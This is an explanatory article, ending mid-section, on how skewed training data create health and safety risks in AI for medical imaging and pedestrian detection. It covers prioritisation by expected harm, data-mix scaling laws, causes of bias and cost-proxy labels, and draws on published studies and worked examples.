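# Examining Training Data for Biases That Affect Health and Safety

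## How skewed data become a safety hazard

AI systems that read medical scans, steer cars or stop dangerous machinery learn most of what they do from recorded examples. Data bias is a systematic difference between what those examples record and what they should represent. A dataset may contain few scans of young women, few pictures of roads at night, or wrong diagnoses for one hospital's patients. A system trained on it tends to make more mistakes with those patients or on those roads, and a mistake can leave a tumour untreated or a pedestrian unseen. Examining training data means finding such differences and working out which could hurt somebody, preferably before the system goes into use.

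### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. Training data are the examples from which a model learns its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds to an input. During development, developers use validation data to compare versions of the model, adjust settings and catch overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. They hold back the test data until the model is finished, then use them to get an independent estimate of how well it works. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinctions in its definitions, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*.

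In medical research, "validation" usually means the final test, while engineers use "validation set" for the data they use to tune a model. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the split to older medical models, which had no internal settings to tune, so validating one could only mean checking the finished product. Its example is a well-known 2016 JAMA paper on detecting diabetic eye disease, which used "tuning set" and "validation set" for what engineers call the validation set and the test set. A team that later reproduced the work switched to the engineers' terms and had to point out the change. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, prefers "tuning data" in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* because US device rules already give "validation" a separate meaning. Because usage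 differs, "the device did well on validation data" may mean that it passed an independent test, or only that its developers adjusted it until it did well. Testing on data from hospitals or devices that supplied no training data is called external testing, or external validation in many medical papers.

The three sets come from a longer process called the data pipeline. Developers decide what the system is for and which data would represent that use, collect the data, label it (this scan shows a tumour, this shape is a pedestrian), remove errors, split the result, evaluate the model and later add new data for updates. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the Act's article on data governance, lists many of these steps, including design choices, labelling and cleaning. Bias can enter at any step. For example, a cleaning rule that removes dark or blurred pictures also removes much of the night-time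 data.

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), an ISO/IEC technical report, defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of "certain objects, people, or groups", with effects that may be negative, positive or neutral. The mention of objects is useful for safety work because a subgroup is any set of cases that share an attribute, such as an age band, a camera model or night-time driving.

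### From a gap in the data to a missed case

Suppose a dataset of chest scans includes few patients from a particular group. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its total error, and these patients contribute little to that total, so training does little to correct the model's mistakes on them. In the clinic, the model then has lower sensitivity for this group, meaning it detects a smaller share of real cases. A doctor who relies on the output may send home a patient with a tumour, and the disease progresses. A second reader may catch the tumour, just as an alert driver may brake for a pedestrian the car failed to detect. But the higher error rate weakens one layer of protection for the same group of patients every time.

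A missed pedestrian is the road equivalent of a missed tumour. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pedestrian detectors on images from 31 European cities, with 194,909 labelled pedestrians, and found a bias against people seen from the side, who are typically crossing the vehicle's path. The paper suggests that a detector trained mostly on people facing the camera might struggle with side views. However, the experiment measured misses without varying the training data, and a detector's design can also produce such a gap.

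A system's overall score can stay high even when it performs much worse for a small group of patients. If 95% of 10,000 sick patients belong to a group for which the system has a sensitivity of 96%, and the other 5% belong to a group for which its sensitivity is 70%, its overall sensitivity is still 94.7%.

| Group | Sick patients | Sensitivity | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 9,500 | 96% | 380 |
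| Smaller | 500 | 70% | 150 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 94.7% | 530 |

The smaller group makes up 5% of the patients but 28% of the misses. Its members have a 30% chance of going undetected, compared with 4% for everyone else. Yet leaving these 500 people out of the test would raise the overall sensitivity only from 94.7% to 96%, a difference that a buyer might well attribute to chance. The problem is even harder to see when the group is rarer. If it made up 1% of the patients, the same 70% sensitivity within the group would lower the overall sensitivity only to 95.7%.

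### Deciding which skew to examine first

A large dataset has more subgroups than anyone can study, so an examiner needs some order of priority. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Spread over subgroups, that idea becomes a sum:

expected harm = Σ (exposure × error rate × severity)

The total harm a system causes is the sum, over all subgroups, of exposure times error rate times severity. Exposure is the number of cases from a subgroup that the system will handle in a given period, the error rate is the share it gets wrong, and severity is the average damage per error. Each term in the sum shows how much of the total harm comes from one subgroup.

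If every miss in the example does one unit of damage, the larger group contributes 380 units and the smaller one 150. The harm a repair could remove is a better guide to what to repair first than these totals. Raising the smaller group to 96% sensitivity would prevent 130 misses. To prevent as many in the larger group, for which the model already has plenty of examples, developers would have to raise sensitivity from 96% to about 97.4%. Severity can also reverse the order of the totals. If the smaller group tends to have a faster-growing form of the disease, so that a miss does three times the damage, its total rises to 450 units.

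All three factors are hard to measure. Severity is partly a judgement, exposure is hard to estimate for people who rarely appear in the records, and the error rate depends on how the product is set up. Khoshkdahan and colleagues varied the confidence a detector must reach for a detection to count. Between the loosest and the strictest setting, the overall miss rate rose from 1.2% to 10.8% for one detector, Cascade R-CNN, and from 7.2% to 60.6% for another, ALFNet. A comparison of subgroups therefore means little unless it uses the finished product's setting. A plain miss rate also leaves out differences in severity. The same team notes that pedestrians who look large in the image are often close to the car, which makes missing them more hazardous.

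When error rates are not yet known, a similar formula in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a shortage of data in their place. Its worked example concerns systems that recognise human activities such as walking and falling. An activity with at least 150 recorded examples, such as walking with 307, scores zero; any other scores its estimated frequency times a risk weight. Climbing stairs has 134 examples, a frequency of 0.080 and a weight of 0.6, which gives 0.048. A forward fall has 122 examples, a frequency of 0.073 and a weight of 1.0, which gives 0.073, so falls score higher than stairs even though they are less common. The paper describes its weights as illustrative, and a small number of examples is only a rough sign of trouble, since a model may accurately recognise an activity that is rare but distinctive.

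### Dangerous is not the same as unfair

Much of the research on biased data comes from the study of fairness, which compares how a system treats different groups of people. ISO/IEC reserves "bias" for what goes into a system and "unfairness" for what comes out. Safety is a separate question, and the AI Act lists biases likely to affect health and safety alongside those that lead to unlawful discrimination. Many biases raise both concerns, but some raise only one.

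An automatic braking system may not protect pedestrians if its camera fails in the dark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied crash records and reported in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) that cars that brake automatically for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without the system, but that there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). A fault like this endangers men and women, old and young, so a comparison between such groups could show no difference.

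Crash records cannot show why the benefit disappears. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that performance also dropped substantially in the dark on a test track, so drivers and roads are unlikely to explain everything. The cause could be a shortage of night images in training or the limits of the camera, and more data would fix only the shortage. The problem persists in newer systems. In March 2026 the US road safety regulator stepped up its investigation of Tesla's driving software in poor visibility, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). One of the crashes behind the investigation killed a 71-year-old woman who was directing traffic around an earlier accident in sun glare. Tesla says it has since updated its cameras and software. Poor visibility can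 also affect detection of some groups more than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), a test of eight pedestrian detectors, found significant differences between the sexes at night.

The same pattern appears in medicine. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited Alzheimer's disease forecasts that give a range meant to contain the true value in a fixed share of cases, such as 90%. The ranges met that target across all patients. For groups at high clinical risk, they fell short of it by 6.1 percentage points on average, while groups defined by sex, age, education and race showed no average shortfall. An auditor who checked only the demographic groups would have passed the system and missed the shortfall among the patients who most needed a reliable forecast.

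A system can also perform equally for both groups and still be unsafe. If the system in the worked example had a sensitivity of 70% for both groups, there would be no gap between them, but it would miss 3,000 people instead of 530. Some methods for making models fairer do close a gap by making performance worse for the better-served group, which researchers call "levelling down". *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) takes this as a sign that present methods may do harm if hospitals adopt them. In the worked example, levelling down would lead to 2,470 more missed patients and no additional detections.

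Some unequal errors injure nobody. For example, a hospital might transcribe spoken answers to a visitor survey with software that makes twice as many mistakes for people with a foreign accent. The severity of these mistakes is zero, so the expected harm is zero however large the difference in error rates. The software may still be unfair, and perhaps unlawful, but a safety examination is the wrong way to assess that. If the hospital later uses the same software to record patients' symptoms, mistakes could cause injury, and the difference in error rates becomes a safety concern.

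### Why the remedy depends on the cause

When a system does worse for one group, collecting more data from that group may or may not help, depending on how the difference got into the dataset. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), a medical imaging paper published in its final form in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, sorts these differences by cause.

They start from a simple picture of where a labelled scan comes from. A patient has some condition, Z, which nobody observes directly. The condition produces visible signs in the scan, X_Z. The patient also belongs to a group, which leaves traces of its own in the scan, X_A, such as denser tissue or the marks of a particular scanner. Finally, somebody records a label, Y. The dataset is unbiased in their sense if

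P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

That is, once the signs of disease are known, the traces of group membership add nothing to the prediction of the label. The equality can fail in these ways:

- The condition is more common among one group's records than another's. This is a prevalence disparity.
- The same condition looks different in different groups, a presentation disparity.
- Different groups get their labels by different standards, an annotation disparity.

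*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes three ways a chest X-ray dataset can be skewed by patients' sex. The dataset may contain proportionally more sick men than sick women. Doctors may diagnose one sex later, so the disease looks more severe in those images. Or hospitals may have different diagnostic habits for men and women.

Any of these differences can be legitimate. Age does raise the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and a model that ignored signs of age in a brain scan would perform worse. As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the link would still exist in an unbiased setting where the system might be used. If it would, ordinary training is usually appropriate, and giving the model the patient's age directly may even help. Otherwise, the model should not depend on the link.

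The right fix for a skewed dataset depends on what caused the skew. Suppose a dataset marks 8% of men and 4% of women as having some lung disease. If men really do get it twice as often, a method that strips signs of sex from the images throws away useful information. If women with the disease seldom reach the clinic, collecting more of their scans, or giving more weight to the existing ones, addresses the cause. If doctors are slower to record the disease in women, more scans labelled in the same way would only add more wrong labels, and the developers need to relabel the data by one consistent standard. The two percentages are the same in all three cases. Jones and colleagues stress that the data alone cannot settle which one is true, so somebody has to find out how the clinic referred and diagnosed its patients.

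Presentation disparities are harder to repair. In one example, local referral policies mean that patients in different places have ultrasounds at different stages of a disease, and a model trained on the scans confuses signs of the stage with traces the local scanner leaves in the images. The researchers know of no general remedy except better data.

Training on equal numbers of patients from each age group may not remove a gap in a model's accuracy. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) trained models to outline breast tumours in MRI scans, using 349 patients from each of three age groups. They scored the overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1. Patients aged 40 or under averaged 0.730 and the oldest group 0.770, a gap of 0.040. Giving every age group the same mix of easy and hard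 cases only reduced the gap to 0.036. The younger patients' tumours were on average 66% larger and varied more in size, which is consistent with a difference in presentation but does not prove one. Training on machine-made outlines, which were already less accurate for younger patients, widened the gap to 0.066. Flawed labels also distorted the evaluation, because the original model's gap appeared to be 0.056 when it was scored against the machine-made outlines.

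How much harm wrong labels do depends partly on whether the model can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker write its prediction as a weighted sum over groups a:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

If an image reveals which group a patient belongs to, the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including a wrong rule for the group with wrong labels. If it does not, both groups share a rule, and the correct labels in one group largely make up for the wrong labels in the other. To test this, researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, in eleven pairings of a medical dataset with an attribute such as age or sex. They also measured how well the group could be predicted from the image, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Where the score was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. As the score rose, the mislabelled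 group tended to lose more accuracy. Sex scored about 0.64 in photographs of the retina and about 0.98 in chest X-rays, so the same labelling errors could have little effect on a model that reads retinal photographs but do serious damage to one that reads chest X-rays.

These faults are in the dataset, so they would cause errors even in a model that fitted the data perfectly. A test set from the same source shares them, so a good score on it is weak reassurance. Testing on such a set can also make a sound repair appear to make the model worse. Jones and Glocker prove that when training and test data follow the same distribution, removing group information that the model would otherwise have used must reduce its predictive power. Such a repair makes sense only if conditions in use will differ from those in the dataset.

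The classification is better established as a way of thinking about bias than as a basis for working tools. Real datasets often mix several mechanisms, and Jones and colleagues knew of no image-analysis method that could handle legitimate and spurious differences at once. They also warn that tasks such as outlining tumours may have a different causal structure from the one they analyse. Later work tries to match the repair to the cause of the bias. *CIPHER* (2026) separates four causal pathways in chest X-rays and argues that generating more artificial images is not enough, because each disparity has to be targeted separately. But *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), which compares ways of producing such images, notes that there is still little systematic evidence on when explicitly causal methods reduce bias better than simpler ones.

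## Missing people and missing conditions

The absence of people or conditions from a dataset is the simplest kind of skew to describe and one of the easiest to overlook. Somebody can check a wrong diagnosis in the records, but a patient who never reached the clinic left no record. An examiner notices the gap only by comparing the dataset with something outside it, and first has to choose what to compare it with.

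### Representative of what?

Representativeness is how well a dataset covers the people, places, devices and other operating conditions of its intended use. A dataset that suits one use can therefore be wrong for another. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a review of common failures in the field, gives the example of scans from a population study. The volunteers may differ from patients referred to a hospital, among whom disease is more common. The review recommends testing on data that match the target population, rather than the usual practice of testing on a random sample held out from the same pool as the training data.

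After developers agree on the population, they must still decide how many examples of each kind to collect. Suppose they are building a system to read emergency chest scans and can collect at most 20,000 training examples. One condition appears in only 1 scan in 1,000 and usually kills the patient if the doctor misses it.

A dataset that mirrors the population would contain about 20 scans of this condition. Mirroring helps the model learn how common each disease is. But 20 scans show little of how the condition varies with age, build and scanner, and a model that missed all of them would lose only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy.

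Another option is to require a minimum number of cases for every subgroup, say 500. Finding 500 cases among consecutive patients would take about 500,000 scans, so developers would probably get theirs from specialist centres, which may have sicker patients and different scanners. A minimum gives the model a fair chance to learn the deadly condition, but it also requires 500 cases of a harmless cyst, and 40 subgroups would use up the whole budget.

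The third answer is to add extra cases where errors do the most harm, based on the expected-harm sum. The deadly condition might then get 3,000 of the 20,000 scans and the cyst very few. A model trained on this set will produce outputs that reflect a 15% rate of the condition, and it will raise far too many false alarms unless the developers correct those outputs for the true frequency.

For training, mirroring the population is the worst of these choices when the condition is rare and deadly. Setting a minimum number of cases is sensible, and severity is a good reason to include more. In test data, estimating overall performance requires the true proportions, or weights that restore them. Estimating performance on the rare condition requires enough cases of it, and the section on validation and test data gives that number.

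### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure compares a group's share of the dataset with its share of a reference population. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) calls the first share the group's allocation, α, and the second its prevalence, γ. If α/γ is 1, the two shares are equal, and if it is 0.5, the group's share of the dataset is half its share of the population.

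Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, labelled pedestrians by age in four public datasets of street images and counted 591 children among 20,115 people, or 2.9%. If children made up 10% of the pedestrians where a car will drive, the ratio of their share in the data to their share on the street would be 0.29. This ratio depends heavily on the reference population used. A count outside a school at closing time gives a different share of children than a census does, and may be closer to the exposure that matters for a braking system.

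Records often lack the attribute altogether. *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images* broke its chest X-rays down by hospital, type of X-ray equipment, sex and number of positive cases. The files for most patients from one hospital lacked both sex and age. Such records belong in a separate row marked "unknown", because spreading them over the known groups would hide that nobody can compare men and women at that hospital. Examiners also have to repeat the count after cleaning the data, which may remove more records from some groups than from others.

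Counting one attribute at a time misses the gaps where two attributes meet. A cross-table shows them. These are the counts by age in the four street datasets:

| Dataset | Time of day | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | Day | 4,568 | 233 |
| EuroCity-Day | Day | 4,498 | 100 |
| EuroCity-Night | Night | 4,165 | 68 |
| BDD100k | Both | 6,293 | 190 |

The miss rates that Li and colleagues report for children at night are consistent with a total of 71 children, only three of them from BDD100k. BDD100k is the only one of the four datasets with skin-tone labels, so the collection has too few labeled children to compare miss rates for light-skinned and dark-skinned children at night.

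Rainy images are nearly as scarce. Annotators marked 277 images as rainy and 3,800 as dry, and could not tell what the weather was in another 1,856. Every detector's miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images include only 20 children. The average gap in miss rates between children and adults was almost the same in dry weather (21.3 percentage points) and in rain (21.6). Three detectors had a statistically significant gap in dry weather but not in rain. A sample of 20 children, too small for a significance test, is a more likely explanation than the researchers' suggestion that rain may reduce the bias.

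A cross-table should also show how many people in each group have each label. A dataset may contain as many women as men even though every patient with the disease is a man, so a model trained on it would have no examples of women with the disease. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* deliberately created this extreme case for an experiment with an imaging method that uses light and sound.

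Full cross-tables become unmanageable as attributes are added. Five attributes with four values each, such as lighting, weather, road type, age band and clothing, form 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. But there are only 10 ways to choose two of the five attributes, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 160 pairs. Each picture shows one full combination but ten pairs, so 16 well-chosen pictures can cover all the pairs. Fifty examples of each pair would take at least 800 pictures, while fifty of each full combination would take at least 51,200.

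On real roads, some values are rarer than others. If the rarest value of each attribute has a frequency of 5% and the attributes are independent, 20,000 pictures will contain about 50 examples of any two rare values together, two or three examples of any three, and almost certainly none of all five. Checking pairs is a compromise that would reveal a lack of children in the rain but could miss the absence of children in dark clothing on wet nights. People who know the roads can add checks for the particular triples that worry them.

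### When more data for one group helps

A low count shows that a group is scarce, but it does not show how much the system would gain from more examples. Rolf and colleagues describe that gain with a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as data grow:

error of group g ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from everyone. Only the group's own examples can reduce the first term of the error, while examples from anyone reduce the second. The exponents p and q set how quickly the benefit of adding examples shrinks, and δ is the error that remains no matter how much data the developers add. The values of σ, τ and δ can differ between groups.

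The constants in this example are invented. Suppose three groups each have 100 examples in a dataset of 10,000, with τ² = 2 and p = q = ½. For the first group, σ² = 1 and δ = 0.05, so its error is 1/√100 + 2/√10,000 + 0.05 = 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.05, or 17%. The developers can collect up to 300 more examples.

| Group | σ² | δ | Error now | With 300 more of its own | With 300 more from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
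| Looks different | 1 | 0.05 | 17.0% | 12.0% | 17.0% |
| Looks like the rest | 0.05 | 0.05 | 7.5% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| Hard to see | 0.05 | 0.25 | 27.5% | 27.2% | 27.5% |

The money reduces error most in the first group, by 5 percentage points. A further 300 examples there would remove only about 1.3 points more. In this example, collecting more data from the third group would waste the money even though that group has the highest error rate, because most of its error comes from δ, which more examples do not reduce. Pedestrians in the dark might be such a group if the camera cannot see them, in which case they need a better sensor.

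From the law, Rolf and colleagues derive the mix of training data that gives the lowest average error for the whole population. If p is the same for all groups, each group's best share is proportional to

(γ σ²)^(1/(p+1))

With p = ½, the power is ⅔, so a group that makes up 10% of the population and has the same σ as everyone else should supply about 19% of the training data. Even developers who care only about average performance should over-represent minorities, because adding an example from a small group improves the model more than adding one from a large group.

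The formula has no term for severity, but multiplying each γ by the harm per error turns average error into expected harm without changing the mathematics. If all errors do equal harm, the deadly condition in the emergency scans gets 1% of the 20,000 places, or about 200. If missing it does 100 times the usual harm, its share rises to 18%, or about 3,500. Sampling in proportion to the population would have given it 20 places. The calculation is rough because it assumes equal values of σ and ignores how so many sick patients would affect false alarms.

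Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, including one of skin lesion photographs, which they divided by whether the patient was under 55. Patients aged 55 or over made up 43% of that population. When their share of the training data fell below about 20%, the model's overall performance worsened sharply. Photographs of older patients improved the model's performance on younger ones, but in the fit, photographs of younger patients helped little with older ones. The older group's exponent p was about 0.20, so halving the part of its error that depends on its own photographs would take 32 times as many photographs of older patients.

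Such fitted numbers are unreliable, and the researchers warn against treating them as instructions. In one trial, they used a pilot sample of book reviews, 2,500 from each of two genres, to plan a larger collection. On average, the plan produced a lower worst-group error than equal or proportional shares did. But across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a collection of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A pilot can help show whether a group needs its own data, but a single pilot is a poor guide to the exact amount.

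Developers who cannot collect more data can give extra weight in training to the examples they have from a scarce group. In the same experiments, this helped most when the group was very small, but it helped less than a better mix of data would have. When a few examples are heavily weighted, the result also depends on which ones happened to be in the dataset.

### Chest X-rays and the sex of the patient

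In the best-known medical experiment on missing groups, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues varied the mix of men and women in the training data and kept the rest as equal as possible. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, labeled for 14 diseases, and confirmed the results on a second collection of 224,316. They trained models on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, with the same number of cases of each disease in the male and female sets. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and tried three network designs. The performance measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.

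Models trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. When only a quarter of the images came from one sex, the average score for that sex across all diseases was still significantly lower than with equal numbers. But models trained on equal numbers did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex, so replacing half the men's images with women's did not measurably lower the scores for men. In the scaling law, the term for men's own data had already flattened out.

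The design supports a causal claim better than most, because the total number of images and the number of cases stayed fixed. The size of the effect in a clinic is less certain, because AUC does not measure sensitivity at the threshold a hospital would use, and because software extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports.

Later experiments on sex have had conflicting results. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, review two in which performance on women's images stayed level or sometimes fell as women's share of the training data rose. To find out why, they continued training partly trained models on 11 mixes of each pair of subgroups, from 0% to 100% of one subgroup, with the total amount of data held constant. For chest X-rays, the mix of ages made no difference, and models did equally well on older patients whether or not this further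 training included them. For photographs of skin lesions, the mix of image sources mattered a great deal, and accuracy on one source was almost 10% lower when the further training left it out.

The distance between the two groups inside the model predicted which groups would benefit from more examples. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before classifying it, and the researchers compared these lists for patients with the same diagnosis. If a sick man and a sick woman produce similar lists, whatever the model learns from one carries over to the other. Three common explanations did not reliably predict the benefit: scarcity in the earlier training, poor results at the start, and an unusual proportion of positive cases.

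They also proved a limit for models in which only the final layer changes. Let ε be the distance between the groups' lists, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. When developers change the mix, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 percentage point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 5 points. At larger distances, the limit is too loose to be very useful. In the team's test with handwritten digits, one pair of groups had a distance of 0.17, which would allow a change of more than 34 points. The practical case depends on the measured correlation between distance and benefit, which was between 0.60 and 0.95 for two large radiology models. Balancing by sex or race did little in those models, while balancing by X-ray angle or type of procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 percentage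 points.

This does not overturn Larrazabal and colleagues' finding on sex. Their training adjusted every layer of the network, and Alloula and colleagues found that the mix can matter up to ten times as much when developers train a whole network as when they retrain only the last layer. A developer who adapts a large existing model may have less need for equal numbers of men and women than one who trains a model from scratch. Alloula and colleagues warn against using their results to avoid spending on data from marginalised groups. Comparing white patients with all others, for example, could miss a serious shortage of data within the second group.

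*Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging* (Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez, 2025) reports that most analyses of bias in the field cover sex and ethnicity, sometimes age, and other characteristics much less. Studies of commercial products often lack even these comparisons. Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* describes a June 2026 review in *European Radiology*, announced by Osaka Metropolitan University. Of 545 studies covering 252 commercial AI products for radiology, only 77 studies of 52 products included both demographic details and an analysis by subgroup.

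The shortage is well known in dermatology, and developers are trying different ways to address it. King's Health Partners (2026) describes a smartphone app for tropical skin diseases that researchers in London are developing with African partners, partly out of concern that patients with darker skin could get less reliable diagnoses. Heise online reported from the Hannover trade fair that DFKI, a German research centre, generates artificial pictures of skin diseases because existing training data contain far fewer images of young people and of darker skin. Artificial pictures are cheaper, but a generator trained on few examples of a disease on dark skin may draw it wrongly.

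### Pedestrians whom detectors miss

In pedestrian detection, the clearest gap is between children and adults. Li and colleagues ran eight existing detectors on 8,311 street images and counted a person as missed if no detected box overlapped the true one by more than half. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. They missed children at a significantly higher rate in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. At night, the gap grew from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points.

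Averages over the eight detectors don't show differences between them that matter for safety. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest adults, at 5.1%, but it missed 26.6% of children, about five times the rate. PRNet, the weakest detector, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. Its gap between adults and children is smaller in percentage points, but it still missed far more children than Cascade R-CNN did.

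Whether a shortage of children in the training data causes the gap is an open question. The researchers point to size, since children and undetected pedestrians both tend to occupy small boxes in the image. They also tested for imbalance by removing up to 80% of the adults from the test images, and the gap remained. Because the detectors were already trained, this check shows that the measurement is stable, but not how training on more children would affect the gap. If small size is the main cause, a sharper camera might help more than extra training images.

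The study's finding on skin tone changed between versions. The 2023 preprint put the finding in its title and reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. In the later version, published in a software engineering journal in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, they missed 29.7% of dark-skinned and 30.2% of light-skinned people, a difference of 0.4 points that is not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors did show a significant difference, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. The preprint also reported a wider gap against dark-skinned people at night. In the later version, detectors on average missed light-skinned people more often at night, but the difference is not significant. Both versions count 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, so a larger sample cannot explain the change.

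The gap for children barely changed, from 19.7 to 20.1 points, so the study can still be cited for its result on age but not for the one on skin tone. The earlier skin-tone figure remains easy to find. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) repeats it and says a major cause is that training images show more light-skinned people, an explanation the study did not test.

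A newer face-detection study, *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and Nijssen, 2026), did vary the training data. It labelled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex and trained a detector repeatedly, leaving out one group at a time. Detection was notably worse for Black people's faces, and leaving them out of training widened the disparity more than leaving out any other ethnic group. Detecting faces is a different task from detecting whole pedestrians at a distance, so this does not restore the withdrawn road result. It does show that leaving a group out of training can matter more for some groups than for others.

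Posture and obstacles also belong in the cross-table. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on European streets and found that hiding a joint of the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the head. A typical case of a hidden lower body is a person stepping out from behind a parked car. Pedestrians with their legs together, who are often standing at a crossing, had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than those with their legs apart.

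The detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with a bent elbow, even though those with straight arms were three times as common in the images. Relevant training data did narrow some gaps. When the team trained a general object detector further on street pedestrians, the effect of a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points, at a setting where the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

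### Equal numbers, unequal results

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) argues that equalizing the numbers in a dataset is not enough to fix errors caused by shortages. The researchers trained models to name the objects in photographs of people, then trained a second model to guess from those outputs alone whether the photograph showed a man or a woman. Random guessing would be right half the time. With the original 22,826 training images, 70% of the guesses were right. After the researchers removed images until each object appeared about equally often with men and with women, 63% were still right.

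Some of that is unavoidable, because the objects actually in a picture also give hints about gender. So for each model, the researchers added random mistakes to the true labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model, then compared how much the two revealed about gender. The model revealed 9.9 percentage points more than the labels before balancing and 10.4 points more after it. In a second dataset, of people doing things such as cooking, the gap grew from 20.5 to 21.6 points. The researchers suspect the cause is features that nobody labelled, and which therefore could not be balanced. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may learn to associate children with cooking, and since children appear more often with women, it will label too many women as cooks.

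The experiment is weaker evidence about safety than the paper's title suggests. It measures how well gender can be predicted from the model's outputs, which can be high even when the model misses equal shares of men and women. Balancing also shrank the dataset to 6,156 images, which made the model worse at its task. Balancing did help when combined with the team's other method, which trains the model to hide gender from a classifier that tries to detect it. That method cut the excess to 4.6 points with the original data and to 2.5 with balanced data, although the model trained on balanced data was much less accurate.

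Better evidence for the objection comes from studies that measured errors directly. The breast-tumour models of Parikh and colleagues were trained on equal numbers from each age group but still did worse for younger patients. Alloula and colleagues review other studies in which equal shares did not always give the fairest result, and one of those studies attributes this to the task being harder for some groups. The reply is that balancing is meant to correct shortages, not to make the task equally hard for every group. Larrazabal and colleagues showed that a severe shortage harms performance and that ending it need not worsen results for the majority, which is reason enough to end it. Balancing also helps to diagnose the cause of a gap. If the gap remains when the numbers are equal, scarcity was not the whole cause, and the examiner should look next at the labels and the measuring instruments.

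## Labels and measurements that are wrong for some people

A dataset can contain every group in the right numbers and still be biased, because the values it records may be further from the truth for some groups than for others. Let D be the thing that matters, such as how ill a patient is, and let Y be the value in the dataset. The records are biased between groups A and B when

E[Y | D, A] ≠ E[Y | D, B]

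where E stands for the average. That is, equally ill patients from different groups get different recorded values on average. Developers may have chosen a poor stand-in for illness, an instrument may misread some bodies, or doctors and annotators may overlook disease more often in some groups.

### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the one they want to predict. Illness is hard to measure, but insurers record every payment, so software meant to predict who will need care often predicts medical costs instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such product at a large US academic hospital. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

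The hospital used the software to choose patients for a programme that offers extra appointments and help from nurses. The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their medical costs for the next year, and this prediction served as a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The software did not use race as an input.

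Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the inputs, the label and the patients' later medical records, a combination that outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at each level of the score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

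The difference came from using cost as the label. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the next year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the score predicted cost about equally well for both. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost would understate Black patients' illness. Everyone in the sample had insurance, and the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and distrust of the health system, as possible reasons for the lower costs.

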